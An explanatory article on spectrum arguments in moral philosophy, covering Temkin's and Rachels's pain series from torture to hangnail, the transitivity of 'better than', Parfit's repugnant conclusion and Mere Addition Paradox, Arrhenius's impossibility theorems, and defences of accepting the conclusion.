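# Spectrum Arguments and the Risk of Reasoning in Small Steps from Clear Moral Cases

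## What is a spectrum argument?

A spectrum argument is an argument in moral philosophy that links two very different outcomes by a long series of small comparisons. Each comparison looks easy, and most people make it the same way. Together, the comparisons imply a verdict on the first and last outcomes that most people reject. Philosophers use such arguments to test basic assumptions about what makes one thing better than another. Derek Parfit and John Broome, who have written a great deal about them, also call them "continuum arguments". The best-known example concerns pain, and the American philosopher Larry Temkin has for many years presented it to audiences as two questions.

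### Two questions about pain

Both questions appear in *Rethinking the Good* (Temkin 2014), an article that grew out of a lecture on Temkin's 2012 book of the same name. In one, he asks his listeners which would be better if they, or someone they love, had to suffer either a pain of a certain intensity for a certain time or a slightly milder pain for two, three or five times as long. All of the roughly forty people at the lecture chose the shorter, slightly more intense pain.

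The other question compares two very long lives. In the first, a person gets fifteen mosquito bites a month throughout and also suffers two years of the worst torture imaginable, awake for 18 to 20 hours a day and wishing to be dead. A pill then erases the memory, and the torture leaves no lasting damage to body or brain. In the second, there is no torture, but the person gets sixteen bites a month. All but one member of the audience judged the second life better. According to Temkin, most people think so however long the lives last.

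Temkin has asked thousands of people such questions, and he informally estimates from his lecture audiences that over 95% give the usual answer to each. If the same people answer both questions, more than 90% must give both of the usual answers. In *Vaulting Intuition*, a critical review of the book, Voorhoeve (2013) objected that Temkin had offered no proper evidence of how people respond. The only relevant study Voorhoeve knew of, by Cowell, Fleurbaey and Tungodden, concerned trade-offs between different people, and only a minority of its respondents endorsed both of the attitudes that give rise to the puzzle. The percentages matter less than they might seem to, because a reader who gives both of the usual answers has a problem even if few others do.

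The question about the milder pain doesn't specify how bad the two pains are or how long they last. Temkin points out that he doesn't need to mention either, because people seem to accept the answer as a general truth about pains of every intensity. This generality lets him apply the answer repeatedly, but it also calls for caution, since someone may agree with a general statement about pain and still hesitate over a particular pair of pains.

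### The series from A to Z

In one series of cases, A is two years of torture, B is four years of pain slightly less intense than torture, C is eight years of pain slightly less intense than B's, and so on to Z, with the duration doubling at every letter. Z lasts 2^26 years, or about 67 million, and its pain is very mild, about as bad as a hangnail. Nebel (2018) presents this series in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, but starts from one year and so ends at 2^25 years. He also assumes that all the lives in the series are equally long and differ only in their pain.

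The intensity numbers in the table below are invented for illustration. Torture scores 26, and each letter scores one less than the letter before it.

| Item | Years of pain | Intensity | Intensity × years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | 26 | 52 |
| B | 4 | 25 | 100 |
| C | 8 | 24 | 192 |
| M | 8,192 | 14 | 114,688 |
| Y | 33,554,432 | 2 | 67,108,864 |
| Z | 67,108,864 | 1 | 67,108,864 |

Temkin thinks that when people compare neighbours in the series, they do something close to multiplying each pain's intensity by its duration. By this crude measure, each item is worse than the one before it except the last, which is equally bad because the intensity halves while the duration doubles. Tripling the duration at that step would make the last item worse, so a careful version of the argument should not fix the multiplier in advance. Pummer (2017), in *Spectrum arguments and hypersensitivity*,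 assumes only that for any duration of a given pain, some much greater duration of a slightly milder pain would be worse.

The size of the steps also matters. If each step covered half of the remaining distance between torture and a hangnail, the pains would keep getting milder but never become as mild as a hangnail, so nobody could infer anything about hangnails from the series. Ken Binmore and Alex Voorhoeve raised an objection of this kind in 2003, comparing the argument with Zeno's paradox, in which Achilles never catches the tortoise. Carlson, in *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox*, replies that the flaw is only technical. A defender can require the same small drop in intensity at every step, which guarantees that the series reaches the mild end in a finite number of steps, or can point out that human beings can tell apart only so many levels of pain.

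The enormous durations are harder to dismiss. Nobody has experienced 67 million years of anything, and Voorhoeve doubts that a creature with a psychology like ours could have a self-interested concern for the whole of such a life. In his book, Temkin replies with a shorter series. A very short man and a very tall man differ by only seven steps of two inches. If seven steps could also lead from torture to a mosquito bite, and the duration doubled at each step, the series would go from one year of torture to only 128 years of mild discomfort. Voorhoeve answers, fairly, that Temkin gives no reason to think pain is like height in this respect.

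A better reply is a series in which no pain lasts longer than a day. Stuart Rachels, the philosopher who first devised the pain series, also described nine headaches. The first is five minutes of agonizing migraine. Each later headache is milder than the one before and lasts twice as long, so the last takes about 21 hours, which he rounds to a day. In his dissertation, *Hedonic Value*, Rachels (1998) reports that most of the migraine sufferers he talked to would take the day of milder pain over the five minutes of migraine. His evidence is as informal as Temkin's, but he regards the headaches as his best case because nobody has to imagine a life of millions of years to judge them.

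### Better, transitive, cyclic

In all these comparisons, "better" means better all things considered, or better after weighing every relevant consideration. A four-year pain may be better than a two-year pain in one respect, because it is milder, and worse in another, because it lasts longer. The question is which is better when both intensity and duration count. According to Temkin, to call A better than B, all things considered, is to claim that from an impartial point of view there is most reason to rank A as more desirable.

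Transitivity is the principle that whenever A is better than B and B is better than C, A is also better than C. "Taller than" clearly works this way, but "beats" does not, since one team may regularly beat a second, which regularly beats a third, which regularly beats the first. Most philosophers and economists have taken it for granted that "better than" works like "taller than", and some, including Broome, think this follows from the meaning of the words.

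People rely on transitivity all the time, mostly without noticing. Temkin's example is a car buyer who has narrowed her choice to seven models. She test-drives two, drops the worse one, compares the winner with the next model, and after six comparisons has her car, without having compared it with every car she rejected. This procedure is sound only if no rejected model is better than the final winner, which transitivity guarantees. Transitivity is also an axiom of expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, on which much of economics and game theory depends.

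A cycle is a series in which each item is better than the next, yet the last is better than the first. Every cycle breaks transitivity, but transitivity can also fail without one. For example, A might be better than B, and B better than C, while A and C are equally good. Rachels's argument needs only the claim that the mild pain in Z is not worse than the agony in A, though he believes that Z is better. Cycles cause a particular problem for choice because, as Voorhoeve points out, someone who judges options to form a cycle must regard each one as worse than another, so a rule against choosing the worse of two options would forbid them all.

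Two kinds of judgement conflict in a spectrum argument. A step judgement compares two neighbours in the series, such as B and C. An endpoint judgement compares the first and last items without relying on those in between. The series from A to Z calls for twenty-five step judgements and one endpoint judgement.

### How the judgements collide

Temkin derives the step judgements and the endpoint judgement from two principles, which he calls Standard Views because he thinks most people hold them. The First Standard View is that quantity can sometimes outweigh quality. For example, a shorter, more intense pain is better than a longer, less intense one if the difference in intensity is small enough and the difference in duration is large enough. The Second Standard View is that sometimes no amount of quantity can outweigh quality. For example, a pain that would seriously damage someone's life is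 worse than a much milder pain that would hardly affect it, even if the milder pain lasts for virtually any length of time.

Here is the clash, line by line.

1. By the First Standard View, A is better than B, B is better than C, and so on down to Y, which is better than Z.
2. A is better than B and B is better than C, so by transitivity A is better than C.
3. A is better than C and C is better than D, so by transitivity A is better than D. After twenty-four inferences of this kind, A is better than Z: two years of torture are better than 67 million years of hangnail pain.
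4. By the Second Standard View, Z is better than A.
5. If one thing is better than another, the other cannot also be better than it. So lines 3 and 4 cannot both be true.

The two views do not contradict each other on their own. Kraut observes in his review of *Rethinking the Good* that one applies to outcomes that are close together and the other to outcomes that are far apart. They conflict when combined with transitivity, because the comparisons between neighbouring outcomes then imply a comparison between the two ends of the spectrum.

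Voorhoeve rightly objects that wording such as "sufficiently low" and "virtually any number" is too vague for a strict proof. Pummer gives a version that avoids this problem, with three premises. First, there is a finite sequence of pain intensities from torture to a hangnail, in which neighbours differ only slightly. Second, for any duration of one pain in the sequence, some duration of a slightly milder pain is worse. Third, "better than" is transitive. Pummer proves that these premises entail that some number of years of hangnail pain is worse than two years of torture, so we must either accept this conclusion or reject at least one premise.

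The puzzle is more vivid when the series runs in the other direction, from the ages of hangnail pain at Z back to A. Each step makes the pain a little worse but halves its duration, and according to the step judgements, each step is an improvement. Twenty-five of these improvements take the person from hangnail pain to torture.

People may attend to different things when they compare neighbours in the series than when they compare A with Z, and Voorhoeve cites psychological research that supports this. When two options are nearly alike in one respect and very different in another, people tend to put too much weight on the respect in which they differ. For neighbours in the series, that means too much weight on duration. When people compare A with Z, they attend mostly to the large difference in intensity, and other studies find that people give surprisingly little weight to how long a pain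 lasts unless something draws their attention to it. Voorhoeve concludes that at least one judgement in the set is suspect, but he does not claim to know which. The research therefore gives no reason to trust either the steps or the endpoint more than the other.

### Other versions of the argument

A spectrum argument does not have to be about pain, but it does need outcomes that can differ in two respects. At each step, the outcome changes slightly in one respect, and a large change in the other more than makes up for it. After enough steps, the small changes add up to a difference so great that most people think no change in the other respect could make up for it.

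Some spectrum arguments make a harm slightly milder at each step while increasing the number of people who suffer it. Kraut describes a series from Temkin's book that starts with ten people who have very serious depression six days a week. The next outcome has fifty people (or a thousand, if fifty seems too few) with slightly less serious depression five days a week. The groups keep growing and the condition keeps getting milder, until an enormous population feels "pretty down" once a month. Each outcome seems worse than the one before it, yet the last seems better than the first. In a version about rescue, a doctor can either cure one young person of a fatal illness or cure a larger group of people of quadriplegia, and it seems the doctor should cure the larger group. Similar steps lead to the conclusion that the doctor should cure a vast number of people of headaches and let the young person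 die.

In population ethics, spectrum arguments trade the quality of lives against their number. They lead to what Parfit named the repugnant conclusion, that for any large population with excellent lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. Similar arguments about political freedom involve smaller and smaller infringements that affect more and more people. Nebel's series about pleasure starts with one year of ecstasy, and each step doubles the time and makes the pleasure slightly weaker. Each item seems better than the one before, yet many people would choose the single year of ecstasy over 33 million years of mild pleasure.

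### Where the argument came from

Examples of roughly this form predate the debate about transitivity. Carlson finds one in a 1936 article by R. F. Harrod, who did not conclude from it that "better than" is not transitive. Parfit was arguably the first to explore spectrum arguments seriously, in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, though Pummer notes that Parfit never used them to argue against transitivity.

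The attack on the transitivity of "better than" began with Temkin's *Intransitivity and the mere addition paradox* (1987), which drew its radical conclusion from one of Parfit's puzzles about population. That article did not contain a pain series. It prompted Rachels to produce the first one in 1993, and Temkin credits him with a wholly original argument. Temkin's "A Continuum Argument for Intransitivity" was published in 1996, before Rachels's journal article (1998), but Rachels notes there that Temkin had worked from its earlier drafts.

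Temkin once claimed that "better than" is not transitive, but by the time his 2012 book collected and extended the arguments, he had changed his mind about what they establish. He now describes his results as impossibility arguments, according to which transitivity and the two Standard Views cannot all be true. He finds each very hard to give up and does not know which of them should go. Rachels went further and rejected transitivity outright.

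### The ways out

Some philosophers and economists accept the conclusion that enough years of hangnail pain are worse than torture, usually because they distrust intuitions about enormous numbers. Others keep the judgements about every step and about the endpoints, and give up transitivity. One can also reject one of the steps and claim that at some point in the series a slight drop in intensity outweighs any increase in duration. A milder version of that reply holds that some pair in the series stands in a relation the philosopher Ruth Chang calls parity. Neither member of such a pair is better, but they are not equally good either. Nebel tentatively suggests that the argument is a version of the paradox of the heap, in which taking away one grain at a time never seems to turn a heap into something else. Hájek and Rabinowicz argue that some items in Parfit's series of populations are only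 "almost better" than their neighbours, a relation that is not transitive.

A person or AI system that settles an unclear case by comparing it with a similar clear one, then treats that case as clear when judging the next, relies on transitivity at every step. Someone could check each step separately, find nothing wrong, and still end up endorsing the torture.

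## How do small steps lead to the repugnant conclusion?

Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) asks, among other things, how many people there should be. If a country's population grows faster, more people will live there later, but each of them may be worse off. Parfit found that attractive ways of judging such outcomes lead to the repugnant conclusion. It says that if ten billion or more people all have excellent lives, we can always imagine a much larger population that would be better, other things being equal, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. Parfit immediately called this "very hard to accept", as Venkatesh notes in *Repugnance and Perfection*, and most people agree.

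The words "other things being equal" set aside complications such as injustice in the larger population. The claim is about which outcome would be better. Parfit (1986), in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, grants that the world's resources would never allow such a choice, but argues that it can still test a moral principle because it is only technically impossible.

### What is a life barely worth living?

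Gustaf Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, defines a life with neutral welfare as one that has the same welfare as a life with nothing good or bad in it. A life is worth living if its welfare is higher than that, and barely worth living if it is only a little higher. Theories of welfare differ on which lives are worth living. A hedonist, who counts only pleasure and pain, would say that a life of a few happy days is, while someone with a longer list of goods might say that it isn't.

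Lives can end up just above neutral for very different reasons. In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Parfit (2016) describes several versions of the huge population, which he calls Z. In Roller-Coaster Z, people have all the good things that people in excellent lives have, but they also suffer so much that the good only just outweighs the bad. In Short-Lived Z, they live for one happy day or one ecstatic hour. He finds this version much less repugnant because these lives still contain some of the best things in life.

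Parfit's standard case is Drab Z, where nobody suffers but there is little to enjoy except "muzak and potatoes" (muzak is bland recorded background music). He later thought this description too simple. Some political prisoners have lived fairly good lives in solitary confinement, so some people like us might live fairly well on muzak and potatoes, while others would find such a life worse than nothing. To avoid this problem, he supposes that the inhabitants of Drab Z have much simpler minds than ours.

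### Total utilitarianism gets there in one step

Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare. If ten billion people each have a welfare of 100, the sum is one trillion. Slightly more than a trillion people with a welfare of 1 each have a larger sum, so on this view that outcome is better. Parfit's analogy is that the greatest mass of milk might be in a vast heap of bottles that each hold a single drop.

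Henry Sidgwick came close to the repugnant conclusion long before Parfit. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* (2006), he pointed out that on utilitarian principles a population should keep growing past the point where average happiness is greatest.

Parfit had an independent reason to take the total view seriously. Suppose a woman has an illness that would give any child she conceives now a permanent disability, but she could wait a few months until she recovers. Most people think she should wait. But if she waits, she will have a different child, so waiting is not better for the child she would otherwise have had. The total view easily explains why she should wait, because the later child's life would contain more of what makes life worth living.

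Parfit also reaches the repugnant conclusion by two routes that rest on much weaker assumptions than total utilitarianism. Rejecting total utilitarianism is therefore not enough to avoid it.

### The continuum argument

The continuum argument has the same structure as the pain series from torture to hangnail. Its main premise, in Parfit's 2016 version, is that if many people have lives that are equally worth living, it would be better if there were instead some much larger number of people whose lives were slightly less worth living. So a world B, with many more people who are all slightly worse off, is better than the excellent world A. C is likewise better than B, and so on down to Z. Since "better than" is transitive, Z is better than A.

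This premise is far weaker than total utilitarianism, because it leaves open how many extra people make up for a small loss of quality. On the total view, a population increase of just over 1 percent is enough to outweigh a drop in welfare from 100 to 99. Suppose someone cares much more about quality and requires ten times as many people for the same drop. If they apply this rate at each step, then after 99 steps they must say that 10^109 people with a welfare of 1 would be better than ten billion people with a welfare of 100. They still reach the repugnant conclusion, but with a larger population than the total view requires.

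At least one version of the continuum argument is valid, although John Broome charges that the argument is invalid. Thomas, in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* (2016), assumes a finite list of welfare levels, with neighbouring levels so close that the difference is like the pleasure of eating one gram of chocolate. He needs only two conditions besides transitivity. The first is that for any population at one level, some population at the level just below is at least as good. The second is that if everyone in a population is equally well off, raising them all to a higher level makes things better. Applying the first condition repeatedly, starting from the excellent lives, leads to a huge population at level 2 that is at least as good as the original one. Raising everyone in it to level 3, which is still barely above neutral, makes the outcome strictly better than the excellent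 lives, even though no downward step has to be an improvement.

Parfit applies the same reasoning to series that don't involve drab lives. One runs from human beings back through their ancestors to the earliest sentient animals. If greater numbers can always make up for a slight loss of quality, then enough of those animals, with slight pleasures like those of lizards basking in the sun, would be better than many people living the best human lives. In another series, he imagines people who stop developing at slightly younger and younger ages, down to newborn babies.

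The argument also has a version about one person. If a much longer life of slightly lower quality is always better, then each of us would do better to live for an enormous time with only the pleasures of a baby who never develops. Nobody's existence is at stake in this version, so a reader who blames the repugnant conclusion on the strangeness of comparing populations of different sizes still has to answer it.

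Parfit suspects that the premise seems plausible because we look at only one small step. He compares it with pollution, where each act does too little damage to seem wrong but the acts together overheat the atmosphere. The comparison is imperfect because someone who ignores a puff of exhaust treats its effect as negligible, while someone who accepts the premise admits that the loss of quality matters but claims that a gain in numbers outweighs it. Parfit had drawn this distinction himself thirty years earlier, between steps that supposedly make no difference and steps that supposedly make things better. He eventually rejected the premise for a different reason, which was that such comparisons are imprecise.

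### The Mere Addition Paradox

The other route avoids a direct trade of quality for numbers. Parfit sets it before anyone had crossed the Atlantic. In outcome A, people live in Europe, Asia and Africa, and the Americas are empty. In A+, the same number of people live in the Old World, as well off as in A, but people also live in the Americas. Their lives are well worth living, though not as good, and this is nobody's fault. In B, everyone is equally well off, at a level between those of the two groups in A+.

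Parfit draws these populations as blocks. The numbers here are invented.

| Outcome | People | Welfare of each | Total welfare | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 billion | 100 | 1 trillion | 100 |
| A+ | 10 billion and 10 billion | 100 and 40 | 1.4 trillion | 70 |
| B | 20 billion | 75 | 1.5 trillion | 75 |

The move from A to A+ rests on the premise that adding people whose lives are worth living, without affecting anyone else, does not make things worse. Anyone who denies this has to say it would have been better if the ten billion people at 40 had never lived, although their lives were good for them and bad for nobody. Some people feel they have no view about this. Parfit asks them to imagine that the extra people are instead victims of torturers who won't let them die. Everyone agrees that this would be worse than A, so we evidently can compare a world with extra people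 to a world without them.

The move from A+ to B uses the premise that if two populations are the same size, the one with perfect equality and higher average welfare is better. A+ and B both contain 20 billion people, so ordinary moral principles apply. In the move to B, the better-off half lose 25 units of welfare each and the worse-off half gain 35 each. B therefore has higher total welfare, higher average welfare and no inequality. Anyone who denies that B is better seems to hold what Parfit calls the Elitist View, that the condition of the best-off people matters most.

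B is better than A+, and A+ is not worse than A, so B is not worse than A. But most people also believe that B is worse than A, because B has twice as many people and they are all worse off than the people in A. The paradox is that this belief and the two premises cannot all be true, so we have to give up at least one of the three.

Parfit considers the objection that the argument is a trick. The extra people harm nobody when they appear, but by the time we reach B, the original group is worse off because of them. He responds by supposing that the world was actually A+ and never became B. We can still ask whether it would have been better if the worse-off group had never existed, and whether a change to B would have been for the better. It is hard to answer yes to the first question or no to the second.

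Welfare in B is only a quarter lower than in A, and many people could accept that B is not worse than A. But we can then repeat the same steps starting from B, adding 20 billion people at welfare 30 and levelling everyone out at 56.25. If we continue in the same proportions, the population doubles and its welfare falls by a quarter each time.

| Rounds | People | Welfare of each | Total welfare |
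| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 billion | 100 | 1 trillion |
| 1 | 20 billion | 75 | 1.5 trillion |
| 2 | 40 billion | 56.25 | 2.25 trillion |
| 4 | 160 billion | 31.6 | 5.1 trillion |
| 8 | 2.56 trillion | 10 | 25.6 trillion |
| 12 | 41 trillion | 3.2 | 130 trillion |
| 16 | 655 trillion | 1 | 657 trillion |

After sixteen rounds, or thirty-two comparisons, there are about 655 trillion people with a welfare of about 1.

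Repeating the argument requires slightly stronger assumptions than a single round does. If C is not worse than B, and B is not worse than A, it doesn't follow that C is not worse than A, because two populations might not be equally good even though neither is better. Arrhenius (2013), in *Repugnant Conclusion*, therefore assumes full comparability, which rules this out. Alternatively, one can strengthen the premise about addition and say that A+ is at least as good as A. Each round then ends in a strictly better population than it started with, so by transitivity the last population is better than the first.

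Parfit came to doubt the addition premise in some cases. According to Arrhenius, he thought that most people would readily judge A+ worse than A if the newcomers' lives were barely above neutral. In the numbers above, the people added in the last round have a welfare of about 0.5, so his doubt would apply there. But even someone who accepts only the first eight rounds has already agreed to replace ten billion excellent lives with 2.56 trillion lives a tenth as good.

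A variant avoids the doubt. It starts with some number of people at 100, then raises them all to 101 and adds a million times as many people at 95. Everyone in the original group gains, and the newcomers are nearly as well off, so it is very hard to deny that this is better. The next step levels everyone out at 99. The original group loses two points each, and a million times as many people gain four. If that is also better, then a vast population at 99 is better than the original one at 100, which is what the continuum argument assumes. The addition route can therefore provide a defence of that premise. Parfit replies that the levelling is not an improvement. He concedes that this reply is "not in itself plausible", but accepts it because he finds the repugnant conclusion even less plausible.

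### Why this is not only a problem for utilitarians

None of these premises involves maximizing anything, so a person can accept them all and also believe in rights, promises, desert and special duties to family. Those commitments don't affect the comparison, because other things are equal between the populations. Arrhenius and Andersson (2022), in *The Repugnant Conclusion*, therefore treat the conclusion as a problem for every moral theory on which welfare matters at least when all else is equal. It is hard to think of a sensible theory on which welfare doesn't matter in such cases.

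### What it costs to average instead

An obvious way to avoid the repugnant conclusion is to rank populations by average welfare. A+ is then worse than A, because the average falls from 100 to 70, so the first step of the Mere Addition Paradox fails. The continuum argument also fails, because any drop in quality of life lowers the average, however many people there are.

Average utilitarianism has a serious drawback: it implies that a million people living at −99 would be better than one person living a life of constant torture at −100. In Parfit's own example, Hell Three, sadistic tyrants make most people's lives much worse than nothing. The tyrants truthfully promise that if their victims have children, the children will suffer slightly less. On the average view, the victims ought to have these children.

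The average view treats happy people little better. Suppose there are ten billion people at 100, and we can add either ten billion people at 90 or a hundred million people in torment at −100. Adding the happy people would lower the average to 95, while adding the tormented people would lower it only to about 98, so the view favours adding the tormented people. Arrhenius calls this kind of result, where it is better to add people with bad lives than people with good ones, the Sadistic Conclusion.

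Average utilitarianism may not escape the repugnant conclusion. Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, point out that it avoids only the choice between A and Z. The problem can return when other people are added to the comparison. Suppose that ten billion people already exist at −100. Adding ten billion excellent lives at 100 would raise the average to 0. Adding two trillion lives at 1 would raise it to about 0.5, so adding the two trillion drab lives is better on the average view.

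### Arrhenius's impossibility theorems

Arrhenius has tried to prove that no ranking of populations can do better. He lists conditions that any acceptable ranking should meet, each as weak as he can make it, and shows that no ranking meets them all.

Thomas reconstructs one of the simpler proofs in three steps, starting with some number of people at welfare level 100. The first step raises them all to 101 and adds a huge number of people at 1. This is not worse, since everyone who was there before has gained and the newcomers' lives are worth living. The second step brings everyone to 2. This assumes that, for any group of better-off people, levelling down is at least as good if enough worse-off people gain from it. The third step raises everyone to 3, which is clearly better. The huge population at 3 is therefore better than the original one at 100.

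The levelling in the middle is the suspicious move, because the best-off people fall from 101 to 2. Parfit rejects a move of this kind because art, science and deep friendship would vanish from the world. Arrhenius's later theorems replace the single large fall with small steps. They assume only that one better-off person may drop by one level if enough worse-off people rise to that level. Repeating this many times, with more and more people at the bottom, produces the whole fall.

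Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, uses this idea in a theorem with five conditions. In plain words, they are:

- **Egalitarian dominance.** A population in which everyone is equally well off is better than a population of the same size in which everyone is worse off than that.
- **General non-extreme priority.** A slight loss to one person is acceptable if it comes with excellent lives, in place of lives barely worth living, for enough other people.
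- **Non-elitism.** One better-off person may drop slightly if enough worse-off people rise to the same level.
- **Weak non-sadism.** For some number of sufficiently bad lives, adding them is never better than adding people whose lives are worth living.
- **Weak quality addition.** Whatever population already exists, there are some excellent lives and some horrible lives such that adding the excellent ones is at least as good as adding the horrible ones along with any number of lives barely worth living.

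The condition about quality is much easier to accept than one that rules out the repugnant conclusion, but total utilitarianism violates it too. It implies that ten billion people at welfare −100 together with slightly more than two trillion people at welfare 1 are better than ten billion people at welfare 100. Arrhenius calls this the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Someone who accepts a huge population of drab lives might still reject one that also includes torment.

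Thomas found a mistake in the proof. The proof works only if the quality condition is a little stronger, so that the same horrible lives work for every existing population instead of varying with it. He doesn't think this change makes the result much less troubling.

Arrhenius argues that giving up the theorem's assumption of transitivity doesn't avoid the problem, because he can restate such results in terms of what people ought to choose, without assuming transitivity. The restated results imply that there is a situation in which every available choice is wrong.

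He leaves unattractive options: abandon one of the conditions, become a sceptic about this part of morality, or explain away the theorems' significance. Budolfson and Spears would abandon the requirement that an acceptable ranking avoid the repugnant conclusion, a requirement they regard as mistaken. Michael Huemer, who argues for accepting the conclusion in *In Defence of Repugnance*, describes it as a theorem that Parfit proved and then recoiled from.

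## Should we accept the conclusion the steps lead to?

Someone who finds every step judgement convincing can give up the endpoint judgement. They would then accept that a vast population with drab lives is better than ten billion people with excellent ones, and that enough years of hangnail pain are worse than two years of torture. Philosophers who recommend this argue that the premises are more secure than our horror at the conclusion, and that we can explain the horror away.

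### Huemer's two comparisons

The main argument of *In Defence of Repugnance* resembles the three-step proof that Thomas reconstructs, but needs only two comparisons. World A has a million people at welfare 100. In A+, the same million people are at 101, and another 99 million are at 1. In Z, all 100 million are at 3.

According to Huemer, A+ is better than A because everyone who would exist in either world has a self-interested reason to prefer it, including the newcomers, who would rather live at a welfare level of 1 than not live at all. Philosophers who think that merely possible people don't count should also prefer A+, since the people they do count are better off in it. The same premise that takes Parfit from A+ to B implies that Z is better than A+. Huemer thinks anyone who denies this must hold that equality makes outcomes worse, and hardly anyone believes that.

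The second comparison is less secure than Huemer suggests. Someone who has nothing against equality can still object to the comparison because the best things in life would vanish, which was Parfit's objection to such levelling. One of Parfit's examples was Mozart's music. Huemer replies with another argument by small steps. He says Mozart's music is only slightly better than Haydn's, which is only slightly better than the next composer's, so it is hard to see where an unbridgeable gap could lie.

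Huemer has another argument that doesn't rely on a series. Jon and Mary are considering a third child, who would have a good life but make them slightly worse off. A friend advises against it, and most people find the advice reasonable. They have the child, Sally, anyway. Twenty years later, everything has turned out as expected, and the friend remarks in front of Sally that it would have been better if she had never been born. Most people find this offensive, though it seems to be the same judgement in the past tense. Huemer trusts the later reaction, because we find it hard to sympathize with people who don't exist yet. Some of the offence surely comes from Sally hearing the remark, so the example gives his view only modest support.

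### Why distrust the endpoint judgement?

Huemer thinks an intuition is a good candidate for revision if it conflicts with other firm intuitions, if we can explain it as a mistake, if several independent arguments count against it, if it lacks support from other intuitions or theory, and if the opposite view has a simple explanation. He argues that the judgement that A is better than Z meets all five tests. The second test matters most here, because explaining the judgement as a mistake is what would entitle us to disregard it.

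Self-interest may mislead us. When we compare two worlds, we tend to picture ourselves living in each, and so we would choose A. But this ignores how many people get to live. In *Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the Repugnant Conclusion* (2020), the philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö adds that if we do judge this way, we should remember that we would be far more likely to exist in Z than in A.

Large numbers are another source of error. Broome warned that numbers beyond a certain size all feel much the same to us. Huemer illustrates this with a joke about a man who panics when an astronomer says the sun will burn out in five billion years, then calms down when he realizes she didn't say five million. Our feelings about an imagined population depend on how well its members live but hardly at all on how many there are. Since Z's only advantage is its size, we would be likely to underrate it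 even if size mattered a great deal.

We are also bad at adding up small quantities. If you could fold a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick in half fifty times, it would be about 18 million miles thick. Most people would guess less than a hundred feet. And we may misjudge the lives themselves. A real life mixes so many goods and bads that we could easily mistake a welfare of −1 for one of 2. Imagining a simpler life of only uniform mild pleasure doesn't help much, because we think how bored we would be and react badly to a life that is supposed to be slightly good.

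### Are ordinary lives barely worth living?

Tännsjö suggests that the lives in Z may be like our own, with ups and downs that leave a net of perhaps one unit of happiness. To make the usual picture less compelling, he imagines A as ten billion blue whales who are never hungry or worried and who each accumulate 1,000 units over eighty years. Z consists of billions and billions of people like us, who spend a third of their lives asleep, a third anxious or grieving and a third quite happy. He doubts that anyone will find preferring Z repugnant.

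He also imagines that A is a last, happy generation that uses up the earth's resources, while in Z humanity lives more poorly for millions of years. This makes Z look much better, but the comparison includes human extinction, which many people think is bad for reasons unrelated to total welfare.

In *On the Repugnance of the Repugnant Conclusion*, Thomas Søbirk Petersen argues that affluent people's lives are well above neutral. Suppose someone loses an arm, has to give up golf and tennis, and never finds anything he enjoys as much. If his life had been barely worth living before the accident, it would now be below neutral, which is hard to believe. Tännsjö had answered that disabled people told him their lives were no worse once they had adapted. Petersen accepts that this is often true, but mentally ill people to whom he taught philosophy at a day centre told him their lives were much worse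 than before their illness and still worth living. The evidence is anecdotal on both sides, but one such person is enough to show that some ordinary lives are well above neutral.

Petersen also points out that "barely worth living" is ambiguous. It could mean that each day of a life is slightly good, in which case the days may add up to a lot. It could also mean that only the total is slightly good, in which case the life might consist of neutral days and one pleasant moment, which is clearly different from an ordinary privileged life.

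Even if Tännsjö is right that our lives are barely worth living, we still have to compare Z with A. Arrhenius thinks it would obviously be better to have the same number of people as now with wonderful lives than to have many more people like us. Petersen isn't sure. He doesn't find it obvious that giving his father a drug that would bring him fifty more very happy years is better than having a child who would live an ordinary life. His example may be persuasive partly because people place special value on having children of their own.

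### Is enough hangnail pain worse than torture?

The simplest defence of this conclusion is that a large enough amount of something slightly bad is very bad. Huemer supports the corresponding claim about pleasure. Many people think fifty years of ecstasy are better than any amount of mild pleasure, but a single second of ecstasy seems worse than a thousand years of mild pleasure. He concludes that people have the first intuition because they cannot grasp how long mild pleasure would have to last to outweigh fifty years of ecstasy. Similarly, many people would presumably accept a second of torture to avoid a thousand years of hangnail pain. But the Second Standard View concerns pains that seriously damage a life, and a second of torture need not do that. Shortening the torture may therefore remove the damage that made it worse than any amount of hangnail pain.

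Huemer also argues that duration can replace intensity. Suppose watching a music video and eating a cucumber sandwich each give you a welfare of 10 for five minutes. You can enjoy them together, at a welfare of 20 for five minutes, or one after the other, at a welfare of 10 for ten minutes, and it doesn't seem to matter which. By analogy, two hangnails for a day should be about as bad as one hangnail for two days. If torture were as bad as some number of simultaneous hangnails, it would then be about as bad as one hangnail that lasted long enough. But someone who thinks torture is worse than any amount of hangnail pain will deny that any number of simultaneous hangnails is as bad as torture.

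Alastair Norcross gives a practical argument for accepting the conclusion. Many people think that one death is worse than any number of mild headaches. If so, one death should also be worse than any amount of inconvenience, and we should drastically lower speed limits to save a few lives. Almost nobody wants to do this, which shows that we trade lives against convenience. But drivers mostly accept a small risk to themselves for their own benefit, which is different from letting one person die to spare others mild headaches. Knutsson (2016) still finds it plausible that torture is worse than any amount of mild discomfort, and reports that several philosophers have defended such views.

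### The joint statement of 2021

Twenty-nine philosophers, economists and other researchers, among them Tännsjö, Broome, Budolfson and Spears, published a joint statement in the journal *Utilitas* in 2021. Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, in *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, agree on three claims:

1. The fact that a theory implies the repugnant conclusion is not enough to show that the theory is inadequate.
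2. The fact that many plausible principles imply it is no reason to doubt that ethics exists or is coherent.
3. Other properties of a theory matter too, and may prove decisive.

"What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?" neither endorses nor opposes the conclusion. It also leaves open whether avoiding the conclusion counts in a theory's favour, so a signatory could regard the conclusion as a serious objection to theories that imply it.

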